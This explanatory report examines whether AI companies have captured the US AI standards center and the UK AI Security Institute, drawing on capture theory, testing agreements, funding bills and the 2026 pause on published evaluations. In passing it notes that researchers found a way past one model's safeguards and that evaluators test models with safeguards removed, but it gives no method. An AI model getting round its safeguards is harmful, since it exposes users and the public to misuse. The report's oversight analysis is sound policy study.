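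The network's work changed little. Members ran a joint test of AI agents in July 2025, under the network's old name. A year later they met in Seoul to continue agreeing on good practice in evaluation, as the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* reports. Not every member government dropped "safety" from its own institute's name. In May 2026 the UK institute announced a closer partnership with its counterpart, the Australian AI Safety Institute.

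## Industry capture through staff, access and shared outlook

AI companies supply the models that both institutes test, and many of the people qualified to test them have worked for those companies. When ministers also drop "safety" from an institute's name and start talking about innovation, some observers will suspect capture, in which an industry's influence steers a public body toward the industry's interests and away from the public's. Scholars have described several ways this can happen, and some scholars ask for much more evidence than accusers usually offer.

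### Aging commissions and purchased rules

In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the law behind the Interstate Commerce Commission. Olney wrote that the commission satisfied the public's demand for supervision of the railroads with supervision that was "almost entirely nominal". He expected it to take the railroads' view more often as it got older. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, note that scholars have long quoted this letter as evidence of capture, though it shows only what one lawyer with a stake in the matter predicted.

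In 1955 the political scientist Marver Bernstein made a similar prediction in his theory that regulatory commissions have a life cycle of gestation, youth, maturity and old age. In his account, they decline once the groups that demanded regulation lose interest, leaving the commission to deal only with the industry. Posner (2014), in *The Concept of Regulatory Capture*, finds the image of aging misleading because companies have to attack an agency and win before it serves them. Weingast (1978) compared several agencies' budgets with what different theories predicted. His tentative results showed enough influence from groups other than producers to rule out the life cycle. Bernstein's theory also cannot explain a change of direction at either AI institute, because both were less than two years old when ministers renamed them.

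The economist George Stigler thought an industry could capture even a new regulator. In *The theory of economic regulation*, Stigler (1971) argued that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit. The state can force people to comply, which no company can do. An industry can use that power to keep out new competitors, hold back substitutes or fix prices. In return, it offers politicians votes and resources such as campaign contributions. Voters rarely resist, because each loses little from any one favor and would have to spend time learning about it.

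Stigler's theory explains why an industry might prefer rules to money. American limits on oil imports cost consumers about $5 billion a year, but by his figures, a $2.5 billion cash subsidy would have been worth as much to the industry. Existing refiners preferred the limits because new refiners could have claimed a share of any cash subsidy.

Stigler tested his theory on the weight limits that states set for trucks in the early 1930s, when railroads were losing freight to them. The limits were stricter where railroads hauled freight over shorter distances, which is where trucks competed with them most. They were looser where farmers owned many trucks and where the roads were better. Carpenter and Moss accept that such studies taught scholars a lot, but object to Stigler's view that a law's purpose can be deduced from its effects. Almost any regulation benefits somebody, so a researcher who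 looks for beneficiaries will find some.

### Regulators who think like the industry

Before the 2008 financial crisis, American regulators repeatedly adopted positions that banks favored, often with plausible arguments and without being bribed. Kwak (2014) suggested in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* that cultural capture helps explain this. Officials are more willing to accept a view from people they see as members of their own group, from people of higher status, and from people they know socially.

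Kwak cites experiments in which such ties affected behavior for no good reason. In one, people offered more money to players whom the researchers had labeled "stars" after a trivia quiz. In another, trainee officers in the Swiss army trusted members of their own platoon more than other trainees, even though platoons were assigned at random.

He also tells a story from 2010, when people setting up the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau visited a large financial company. An executive introduced himself to someone he took for a member of the bureau's team. The person replied, "No, I'm one of you," and explained that they worked for a bank regulator.

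Stories like this are easier to find than proof of cultural capture. In a 2013 blog post, *Tobin Project Book on Regulatory Capture*, Kwak recalled that the hard part of his research was telling cultural capture apart from "plain old ideology". An official may agree with bankers because she spends her days with them, or because she believed in free markets before she met any. Three years later, in *Cultural Capture in Black and White*, he conceded that regulatory decisions always have several possible causes and that data on officials' social lives are scarce.

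### What an accuser has to show

Carpenter and Moss set a three-part standard for proving capture. First, the accuser must describe the public interest in terms that evidence or argument could refute. Second, the accuser must show that policy shifted away from that interest and toward the industry's. Third, the accuser must show that the industry acted on purpose, and effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift.

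A motive alone does not prove capture. If neighbors heard a son arguing with his father days before the father was murdered, the police would want to question the son, but no court should convict him on that evidence. Carpenter and Moss think the Civil Aeronautics Board comes closest to meeting their standard. According to Stigler, the board had not allowed a single new major airline since its creation in 1938. But they say that even in this case, proof that the airlines caused the policy remains elusive. They admit that such a strict test will miss some real cases, but think false accusations are currently the bigger problem.

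Carpenter and Moss treat capture as a matter of degree. Under weak capture, industry influence reduces the benefits of regulation, but the public is still better off than it would be without regulation. Under strong capture, the public would be better off if the government abolished the policy or replaced it completely. They use "corrosive capture" for influence that weakens rules or their enforcement. This is closer to what critics fear at the AI institutes than the barriers against new competitors that Stigler described.

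The account of the public interest is the hardest part to apply to these institutes. Carpenter suggested in ProMarket, an online publication on economics and politics, deriving it from the statutes Congress has passed. Dodd-Frank provides such a benchmark for the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, but the US center has no statute. A critic could judge the center by the Biden administration's 2023 announcement and a defender by Howard Lutnick's 2025 task list, and they would probably reach opposite conclusions about the same conduct.

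### What companies could gain from bodies without powers

Neither institute can keep competitors off the market or fix prices, so companies lack the main reason Stigler gave for capturing a regulator. They could still want other things from the institutes.

A good test result can help a company in a dispute with officials who do have power. In June 2026, Anthropic cited the US center's favorable opinion of its safeguards while trying to get export controls lifted. The U.S. Department of Commerce had said in its 2025 statement that the center would regularly work with the department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers those controls.

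Voluntary tests may also help companies avoid binding laws, much as Olney expected nominal supervision to protect the railroads. When OpenAI signed its agreement with the center in August 2024, its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that it was important for this to happen "at the national level". TechRepublic's *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* interpreted this as a dig at SB 1047, a California bill on AI safety that OpenAI had criticized. The bill would have penalized companies that broke its rules, whereas the agreement was a voluntary memorandum. Altman may have thought national testing more sensible than fifty state systems, but OpenAI stood to gain whatever his reason.

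Finally, companies could benefit from influencing how the institutes measure risk. If an institute's tests become the usual way to judge whether a model is safe, others may pay little attention to dangers the tests leave out.

### Terms of the agreements

The public knows the agreements between governments and developers mainly from announcements.

| | US center, August 2024 | US center, May 2026 | UK government, February 2025 |
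|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | Anthropic and OpenAI | Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI | Anthropic |
| Purpose | Safety research and testing | National security testing and research | Use of AI in public services and science |
| Access to models | Before and after release | Before and after release, often with safeguards reduced or removed | Not part of the announced terms |
| Commitment | Not legally binding | Voluntary | Not exclusive; no published financial terms |

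NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* called the 2024 agreements the first of their kind. Commerce later renegotiated them. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing With Google DeepMind* reports that the center had completed more than 40 evaluations by the time of the 2026 agreements, some of them on unreleased models. The 2026 agreements allow testing in classified settings, and experts from other agencies may take part. The announcement says that the agreements support "voluntary product improvements" and mentions no minimum testing period, duty to fix flaws or right for the center to publish its findings.

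The British agreement with Anthropic concerns the government's role as a customer. Peter Kyle's department announced the agreement together with the renaming of the UK institute. *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic* (Meyer, 2025) reports that the government would explore how Anthropic's assistant, Claude, could improve public services, and would use the company's data on how people use AI to adapt its workforce and innovation strategies. The government hoped to sign similar agreements with other developers. The department that oversees the institute therefore wants good commercial relations with companies whose models the institute tests.

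### How dependence could soften a test

A company that can withdraw its models from testing has influence over an evaluator, even if the evaluator's staff care only about safety. Suppose five developers each submit a model with ten serious flaws. A gentle test finds four flaws per model, or 20 in all. A strict test finds eight per model, but if it annoys three developers enough to withdraw, the evaluator finds only 16. In this hypothetical case, an evaluator who wanted to find as many flaws as possible would choose the strict test only if more than half the developers would stay.

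If developers got a gentler test by threatening to leave, this could meet Carpenter and Moss's definition of capture. It would be weak capture, since finding 20 flaws is better than finding none. If no developer had made a threat and the evaluator was only being cautious, the test would be just as gentle, but there would be no proof of industry action.

Developers can threaten to withdraw access more credibly in Britain than in the United States. Anthropic reportedly withheld its latest model from the UK institute in September 2026. Since the export controls of June 2026, developers in the United States have had to consider that the department asking for voluntary access can also take their models offline.

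Evaluators need more from a company than access. To find out what a malicious user could do with a model, the center often needs a version without the usual safeguards, which only the developer can provide. Staff may also need the developer to explain how a safeguard works or why a result looks odd. Over several months of this work, testers and company engineers will probably get to know each other, which is how the social ties Kwak describes develop.

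Recruitment could strengthen those ties. Paul Christiano worked at OpenAI earlier in his career. A tester who hopes to work for a developer next year has a reason not to embarrass it. But developers also hire people who are good at finding flaws, so an ambitious tester might want to find as many as possible. Nobody seems to have published a count of the people who have moved between the developers and either institute, so it is hard to say which incentive matters more.

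Working for a developer also doesn't necessarily make someone sympathetic to its commercial interests. Kwak contrasts bank regulators with staff at the Environmental Protection Agency, who often take the job because they want to protect the environment. Some AI researchers are similarly committed to safety and may identify more with that field than with their employer.

Lutnick's decision to make the center industry's main contact in government creates another route to capture. Companies will bring the center their complaints and requests, and staff who hear mostly from companies may come to see the companies' problems as the important ones. Researchers and consumer groups have no equivalent office. But an agency that evaluates products has to talk to their makers, and its staff can learn things from them that they could not learn elsewhere.

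### Research on capture in AI policy

The most careful study so far, *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024), predates both renamings. It draws on 17 interviews, held in January and February 2024, with AI policy experts, none of whom worked for a developer of general-purpose AI. The interviewer showed the experts a list of ways industry can influence policy, let them add others, and asked which mattered most.

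| Channel of influence | Interviews that named it, out of 17 |
|---|---|
| Setting the agenda | 15 |
| Advocacy, such as meetings and lobbying | 13 |
| Funding and influencing academic research | 10 |
| Withholding or selecting information | 9 |
| Status of executives and technical experts | 7 |
| Influence on the media | 7 |

Most of the experts worried about industry influence but did not think US AI policy was captured. They mainly feared weak rules or none at all, and only three interviews dealt with companies using regulation against competitors. The experts also named 14 goals for AI regulation, which shows how hard it would be to agree on the public interest.

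Interviewees disagreed about the revolving door, meaning moves between government and industry. Their examples came mainly from legislative politics, such as a senior Senate aide who joined Microsoft. One interviewee compared AI with nuclear energy in the 1950s, because few credible experts were independent of the industry. No interviewee suggested that officials identified with AI companies in the way Kwak describes for bank regulators.

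One interviewee mentioned NIST, where companies had submitted many comments on the AI Risk Management Framework. A large number of comments can leave officials unable to check what they receive, but Wei and colleagues treat the NIST example only as a possible, limited case. Their counts may also partly reflect the list the interviewer supplied.

*Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, a larger and more critical study by Birhane, Angius and colleagues in 2026, identified 249 instances of capture mechanisms. According to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight*, the researchers analyzed news articles published around large global AI events and found 27 patterns already familiar from industries such as tobacco and oil. The most common types were attempts to shape public debate and attempts to get around laws on subjects such as copyright, privacy and competition.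 Claims that regulation stifles innovation were among the most frequent justifications.

Birhane and colleagues consider the situation an emergency, but their method is better suited to showing that companies try to influence policy than that they succeed. An article about a company's lobbying can help meet the last part of Carpenter and Moss's standard, but a count of such articles does not show that policy would have been different without the lobbying. Lutnick's complaint in 2025 that regulation limited innovators resembles the industry's argument, but he could have held that view without any company's help.

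*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) says AI agencies might be vulnerable to capture because of rapid change, companies' superior information and the concentration of resources in a few firms. Officials who know they lack expertise ask people with a stake in the answer. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) agrees that capture need not involve corruption, and uses the risk of capture as an argument against a central AI regulator. It adds that AI threatens the income of doctors, lawyers, teachers and others, who might try to turn such a regulator against AI companies.

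### The evidence on the two institutes

The most plausible example of a shift toward industry at the UK institute is the decision to drop bias from its mandate. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research body, told Meyer that this risked leaving "a whole range of harms" unaddressed. Developers would gain if nobody in government examined their models for bias. But Kyle said other programs in his department covered bias, and no evidence has emerged that a company asked for the change.

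The institute's later conduct also fits capture poorly. It increased its research on loss of control and published unwelcome findings about an OpenAI model. Meyer was wrong to write in February 2025 that it no longer appeared to focus on AI running amok. Anthropic reportedly refused it access in 2026, which is further evidence against capture because a company has less reason to keep its model from an evaluator it controls.

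The June 2026 pause on the US center's reports looks more like industry capture. It spared American developers public criticism, and the known exceptions were reports on Chinese models. But officials ordered the pause while they were setting up a classified testing process, so they may have wanted secrecy or control for their own reasons. Evidence that a developer requested the pause would be important, but nobody has reported such a request.

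The administration's treatment of Anthropic that month is hard to reconcile with general control by industry. According to a PBS NewsHour interview by Sy and Hudgins, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told White House officials that researchers had found a way past the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable 5. Trump's team immediately imposed the export controls, and Anthropic cut off all users because it saw no other way to comply. Many cybersecurity experts who had seen the research thought the government had overreacted, since other models could do some of the same things. Dozens of researchers and technology workers protested in an open letter.

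Earlier that spring, the center had lost a new director, reportedly because he had worked for Anthropic. Under Stigler's theory, a powerful industry could place its people in an agency, but here experience at a leading company seems to have disqualified someone. Since the Pentagon was already in a dispute with Anthropic, this may reflect hostility to that company more than independence from the industry.

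Jassy's role also shows why "the industry" can be a misleading term. One company's chief executive persuaded the government to act against another company's product. This resembles the use of state power against competitors that Stigler described, but Amazon is also a large investor in Anthropic, so it had something to lose. Jassy may just have been reporting a danger.

AI companies have also lobbied for more money for the center. This could be evidence against corrosive capture, since companies that wanted weak testing would seem to have no reason to ask for more of it. It could also be an attempt to keep out a stricter agency by supporting a friendly one, as Olney's advice suggests. The powers that companies want the center to have are better evidence than their support for it. A developer that wanted the center to be able to demand models and publish results would be hard to accuse of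 seeking nominal supervision.

### When a president agrees with the industry

In 2025 Trump and many AI companies both wanted light regulation, so the center's new task list would have looked much the same whether Lutnick was following the president or the companies. Carpenter and Moss consider deregulation less likely to be capture when it results from elections than when an agency starts it. Trump had campaigned on a platform that promised to repeal Biden's AI order, and Lutnick, his appointee, then changed the center's tasks openly. This is better evidence of political control than of capture, although voters had not been asked about the details.

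Industry could still have influenced the president rather than the center. David Sacks and Sriram Krishnan, the two technology investors who helped shape his early AI policy, may have brought the industry's outlook into the White House. The center's staff would then have received it as an ordinary instruction. Carpenter and Moss's definition also covers capture at that level, but their standard would require evidence that companies had caused the policy. Trump may have chosen the two men because he already agreed with them.

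The events of 2026 are more informative, because the president's aims and the industry's began to differ. Amrith Ramkumar of the Wall Street Journal told Sy and Hudgins that people in the industry had worried for weeks about the administration's change of position on regulation. The government nevertheless introduced a review of the most capable models before wider release, and used export controls against one of the leading developers. If companies had been directing policy, it would probably have stayed closer to what they wanted.

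Companies may still have influenced details such as the cut in the June order's review period from a reported 90 days to 30. They had an obvious interest in a shorter delay, but officials could have shortened it themselves to get defensive tools to network operators sooner. Drafts and meeting records from those weeks could show whether a developer asked for the change and whether officials made it because of that request.

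## Support from industry and Congress as protection

AI companies have asked Congress to fund the US center and write it into law, and critics suspect these same companies of wanting to capture it. Such support may threaten an agency's independence, but political scientists have long argued that an agency without outside support cannot do much.

### Why agencies look for allies

Norton Long wrote in "Power and Administration" (1949) that "the lifeblood of administration is power." Long thought American parties were too divided for agencies to get all the power they needed from the president, so agencies had to gather support from legislators and the people they served. A bureau chief with powerful supporters outside the agency could sometimes hold out against his own department head.

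Francis Rourke's *Bureaucracy, Politics, and Public Policy* (1969) treats an agency's constituency as one of the main sources of its power, along with expertise. The Department of Veterans Affairs serves voters in every congressional district, while USAID mostly served foreigners, who cannot vote in American elections. This may be one reason USAID lost nearly all its staff in 2025 and Veterans Affairs lost very few. Rourke also saw a drawback, since an agency will find it hard to act against a constituency it relies on.

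Terry Moe explained in "The Politics of Bureaucratic Structure" (1989) why these groups fight so hard over an agency's legal design. Like the founders in Horn and Shepsle's account, a group whose allies hold office fears what their successors will do, so it wants its gains written into statute. Its opponents often have enough votes to demand features that weaken the agency. When Congress created the Occupational Safety and Health Administration in 1970, for example, it had a separate commission hear appeals against the agency's penalties, as a concession to business groups and their Republican allies.

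Some constituencies protect an agency much better than others. It helps if the benefits are concentrated among a few members. Suppose a testing program is worth $2 million to each of five developers and 10 cents to each of 100 million users. Both groups gain $10 million in total, but only a developer has reason to pay a lobbyist. Supporters also need an organization to represent them and an ally on the right congressional committee. Authorizing committees write an agency's tasks into law, and appropriations committees supply its money each year. A hostile chair can hold up a bill that most members would vote for.

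The US center does well on the first two criteria because a handful of developers benefit directly from its tests and already have trade associations in Washington. Its support on the congressional committees has been less reliable.

### The campaign for a statute in 2024

In April 2024, more than 80 organizations asked Congress to fully fund NIST's request for AI work in the next fiscal year (Federation of American Scientists, 2024). The Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), a trade association, and Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, led the main campaign for a statute. More than 45 organizations joined their July letter asking Congress to authorize the institute (Gastfriend, 2024, *Leading Tech Advocacy and Industry Groups Call on Congress*).

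By October, a new letter from ITI and ARI (2024) had more than 60 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Anthropic and Google do not appear among the signatories of the two groups' earlier letter. The other signatories of the new letter ranged from the arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin to the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns against catastrophic risks.

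A group this varied had to find reasons that all its members could accept. In the October letter, the group asked congressional leaders for a body that would test "the resilience and safety of AI systems", but it argued mostly from American innovation, leadership and national security, and warned against letting "other countries write the rules". Supporters were therefore already defending the institute on grounds of competitiveness before Trump won the 2024 election.

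The Center for AI Policy's *It's Time for Congress to Support the AI Safety Institute* warned that without a statute, a department could change the institute's scope or even eliminate it. Of the reasons given for congressional support, this one fits Moe's theory best. Howard Lutnick changed the institute's scope the following June.

Committees in both chambers had approved bills to authorize the institute by then. According to Axios' *Senators revive bipartisan AI innovation bill* (2026), supporters hoped to attach the Senate version to the annual defense bill, which Congress nearly always passes. More than 60 organizations had supported the institute, but objections from a few well-placed Senate Republicans were enough to keep the measure out of the defense bill that passed. One of them, Ted Cruz, now chairs the Senate Commerce Committee.

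### How the allies adjusted to Trump

Companies continued to support the institute after the change of president, but some were open to a different kind of body. In March 2025, when the White House was collecting suggestions for its AI Action Plan, Anthropic asked it to preserve the institute. OpenAI suggested that a reimagined institute might run a voluntary partnership and let companies deal with the federal government through a single office. Three months later, Lutnick made the center industry's primary point of contact. He could have had the idea independently, since it suits any administration that wants light regulation.

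ARI welcomed Lutnick's announcement. In the statement MacKenzie relayed, ARI's president, Brad Carson, said the center's continuation reflected support from lawmakers of both parties, industry groups and the public. Carson had an interest in saying so because ARI had led the campaign.

Senators Todd Young, a Republican, and Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, reintroduced their bill in February 2026. Young's office said they had rewritten it to reflect the AI Action Plan and the center's "pro-innovation rebranding" (Office of Senator Todd Young, *Young, Cantwell Reintroduce Future of AI Innovation Act*, 2026). The bill went to the Commerce Committee, now chaired by Cruz (U.S. Congress, *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026*, 2026).

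Supporters still valued it for different reasons. In endorsements collected in the Office of Senator Todd Young's *Future of AI Innovation* (2026), Carson praised it for sustaining American leadership, while Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI mentioned best practices for AI safety. A software trade association complained that the UK institute had ten times the center's staff and funding. Other estimates show a smaller gap, but the claim was a useful argument for a bigger budget.

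OpenAI's requests became more ambitious during 2026. In June its chief executive, Sam Altman, asked lawmakers to spend more on testing but not to require federal approval before companies release a model, according to The Next Web's *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing*. Some people outside the company also preferred the center to the classified process in Trump's June order. *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint* (thezvi, 2026) relays the argument that mostly unclassified testing by a civilian agency is less likely to turn into a licensing system. The center's lack of power is therefore part of its appeal to a company that dislikes licensing.

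By September, OpenAI wanted mandatory national rules, including independent assessment, incident reporting and "pre-deployment evaluation gates" (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*). This is harder to dismiss as a request for nominal supervision, but the company also wanted federal law to override state laws. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026), an annotated analysis of OpenAI's June proposal, found that the proposal specified this override far more fully than the measurement methods and risk thresholds on which the rest depended.

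### What Congress has offered

An authorization sets an agency's tasks and suggests how much it may receive. The agency cannot spend anything until Congress also passes an appropriation.

| Measure | Amount for the center | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Appropriation for fiscal 2026 | Up to $10 million | A stopgap continues 2026 funding levels until 11 December |
| President's request for fiscal 2027 | $28 million | Awaiting a full-year spending bill |
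| AI Security and Innovation Act (H.R. 9363) | $20 million a year, 2027–2032 | House Science Committee approved it in June; no report of a later vote |
| Amendment to that bill | $100 million a year | Its sponsor withdrew it |
| Great American Artificial Intelligence Act | $300 million over 2027–2029 | A draft, with disputes over state laws |

Congress also gave the center $10 million in each of the two years before 2026, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* (2026), so neither the 2024 letters nor the new name changed its appropriation.

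Congress's spending agreement for 2026 gives the center limited protection. Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations* quotes the agreement, which directs at least $55 million to NIST's AI work and "up to" $10 million of that to the center. NIST could therefore give the center less than $10 million and spend the difference on other AI research. But the agreement also requires 45 days' notice of layoffs and forbids cuts to the programs it lists unless the appropriations committees approve. Congress set these conditions seven months after Lutnick rewrote the center's tasks, and has to renew them with each spending bill.

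On 25 June 2026 the House Science Committee voted unanimously for a bill that would put the center into law and rename it the Center for AI Security and Innovation. The bill's sponsor, California Republican Jay Obernolte, thought $20 million a year "insufficient" for the work the bill assigned. He proposed $100 million, then withdrew the amendment because he could not yet say how much the center needed, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, also favored more money but did not want the amount to endanger the bill. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat, said she would have supported Obernolte's amendment.

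They probably agree partly because the bill would constrain anyone so little. The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026) gives the center no regulatory or enforcement powers. The Commerce Secretary, acting through the head of NIST, would appoint the director, and the text includes no fixed term or protection from removal. The center could hire no more than 15 technical experts under special pay rules. It could not publish information from a company without that company's consent. These limits resemble the concessions Moe described, although the text does not show who asked for them.

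The law would also expire after five years. If Trump signed it in December 2026, the center would lose its legal basis in December 2031, less than three months into the last fiscal year for which the bill authorizes money.

The bill would still help the center. It covers both classified and unclassified evaluations, so the center could claim a part in the secret testing that Trump gave to other agencies. The center's director would join White House discussions of AI policy and could send findings directly to the National Security Council. A Commerce Secretary who wanted to close the center would first need Congress to change the law.

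The larger House proposal would require more of companies, and it divided Congress much more. Cybersecurity Dive describes a 269-page draft under which the center would certify private auditors, and the largest developers would have to hire one. The draft would also override state AI laws for three years, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026). Democrats attacked that provision, while Republicans complained that the new rules could harm innovation. Tying the center to such a bill could bring it more money and a stronger role, but it also gives lawmakers who don't object to the center a reason to vote against the bill.

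### The stalled bill and the 2027 budget

The administration has also asked for more money for the center. *NIST Budget Update*, a June presentation (Gates and Szakal, 2026), lists the center's current funding as $11 million and the request for fiscal 2027 as $28 million. But Trump's budget would cut NIST's laboratory programs from about $844 million to $729 million. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told Obernolte in July that the center "can certainly benefit from more resources" because companies pay experts so much more than the government does.

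The first purpose listed for the extra $17 million is to speed up AI innovation, foreign adoption of American AI and U.S. dominance over competitors, followed by testing for cyber, chemical and biological threats. A larger budget could therefore move the center further from its original purpose, depending on how its managers divide the money.

Congress has not yet decided. The House version of the 2027 spending bill gives NIST's laboratory programs $725 million, slightly less than Trump requested, so any increase for the center would probably mean less money for other laboratories. In September Congress passed the stopgap by large majorities, according to Harvard University's *Congress Extends Government Funding Through December 11* (2026).

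The wider effort to pass an AI law stalled that month. CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026) reported that some House Democrats wanted to delay the recess until lawmakers passed safeguards. Gold and Wu (2026), in *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress*, found that OpenAI was the strongest supporter of bipartisan talks in the Senate Commerce Committee. Those talks at least gave the center's allies a chance to be heard in the committee that Cruz chairs.

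### Requests to publish

After officials paused the center's public reports in June 2026, legislators had a chance to defend its work as well as its existence. The Republican senator Ted Budd wrote to the White House on 26 June, and the Democrat Ro Khanna wrote to Lutnick in August. ABC News dates the first questions from Congress to Khanna's letter, but Budd's came earlier. Both were responding to press reports or missing publications, much as the fire-alarm theory of oversight would predict.

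In his letter, Senator Budd endorsed the administration's efforts to secure important computer systems and made the modest request that it let the center publish "to the extent possible". He argued that open findings help American researchers, and his main example was the center's work on Chinese models. Within a month, the center released reports on two Chinese models. Nothing shows that the letter caused this, but officials could act on much of Budd's argument without publishing anything about an American model.

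The House Science Committee could have done more to protect the center's reports. Its text of H.R. 9363 dates from 22 June, nearly two weeks after the Wall Street Journal revealed the pause. Under the bill, the director "may" publish evaluations, and the heading describes publication as optional. Officials could still have ordered the pause if the bill had been law in June. Members of both parties supported the center when the committee voted on 25 June, but they did not make its reports harder to stop.

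### Why allies can save an agency and help change it

An agency's supporters may agree that it should exist but disagree about its purpose. In this invented example, each number measures how much a supporter values one version of the center.

| Supporter | Original institute | Redirected center | No center |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer that wants a helpful tester | 5 | 6 | 0 |
| Legislator worried about China | 3 | 7 | 0 |
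| Group worried about losing control of AI | 8 | 3 | 0 |

All three would oppose closing the center, but only the third group would object to redirecting it. The developer and the legislator would welcome the change. The third group would also have little leverage afterwards, because if it stopped defending the center and the center closed, it would lose the 3 points it still had. A new president who understood this would redirect the center instead of abolishing it, and could expect its supporters to help fund the new version.

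The bills changed in a similar way. In 2024, the House bill's stated purpose was American leadership in evaluating "the robustness, resilience, and safety" of AI systems, according to Tech Policy Press' *Nine AI Bills Pass US House Science, Space and Technology Committee*. The purpose given in AIP's *AI Security and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026) is almost the same, but mentions only evaluating AI systems, without those words. The sponsors may have dropped "safety" to get the same testing past a different president. Even so, if the bill passes, Congress will have given the center Lutnick redesigned a legal basis, and a later administration that wanted to restore the original would have to work around the statute.

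It is unclear how much the allies helped the center survive. The administration tried to dismantle the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which lenders had fought for years, and that contrast is consistent with the allies' support having mattered. But Lutnick had praised NIST's AI work before he took office, and a small body that could test Chinese models was useful to him whatever companies thought. An account of who argued for the center's staff during the dismissals of early 2025 would be much better evidence than the letters.

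There is no sign that the same allies tried to keep the original mission in 2025, and their objections to the pause on reports have had little effect since. Reports on American models would probably most benefit the organizations that buy the models, such as hospitals, banks and schools. But each would gain only a little from knowing a model's flaws, and the companies that sell the models are far better organized.
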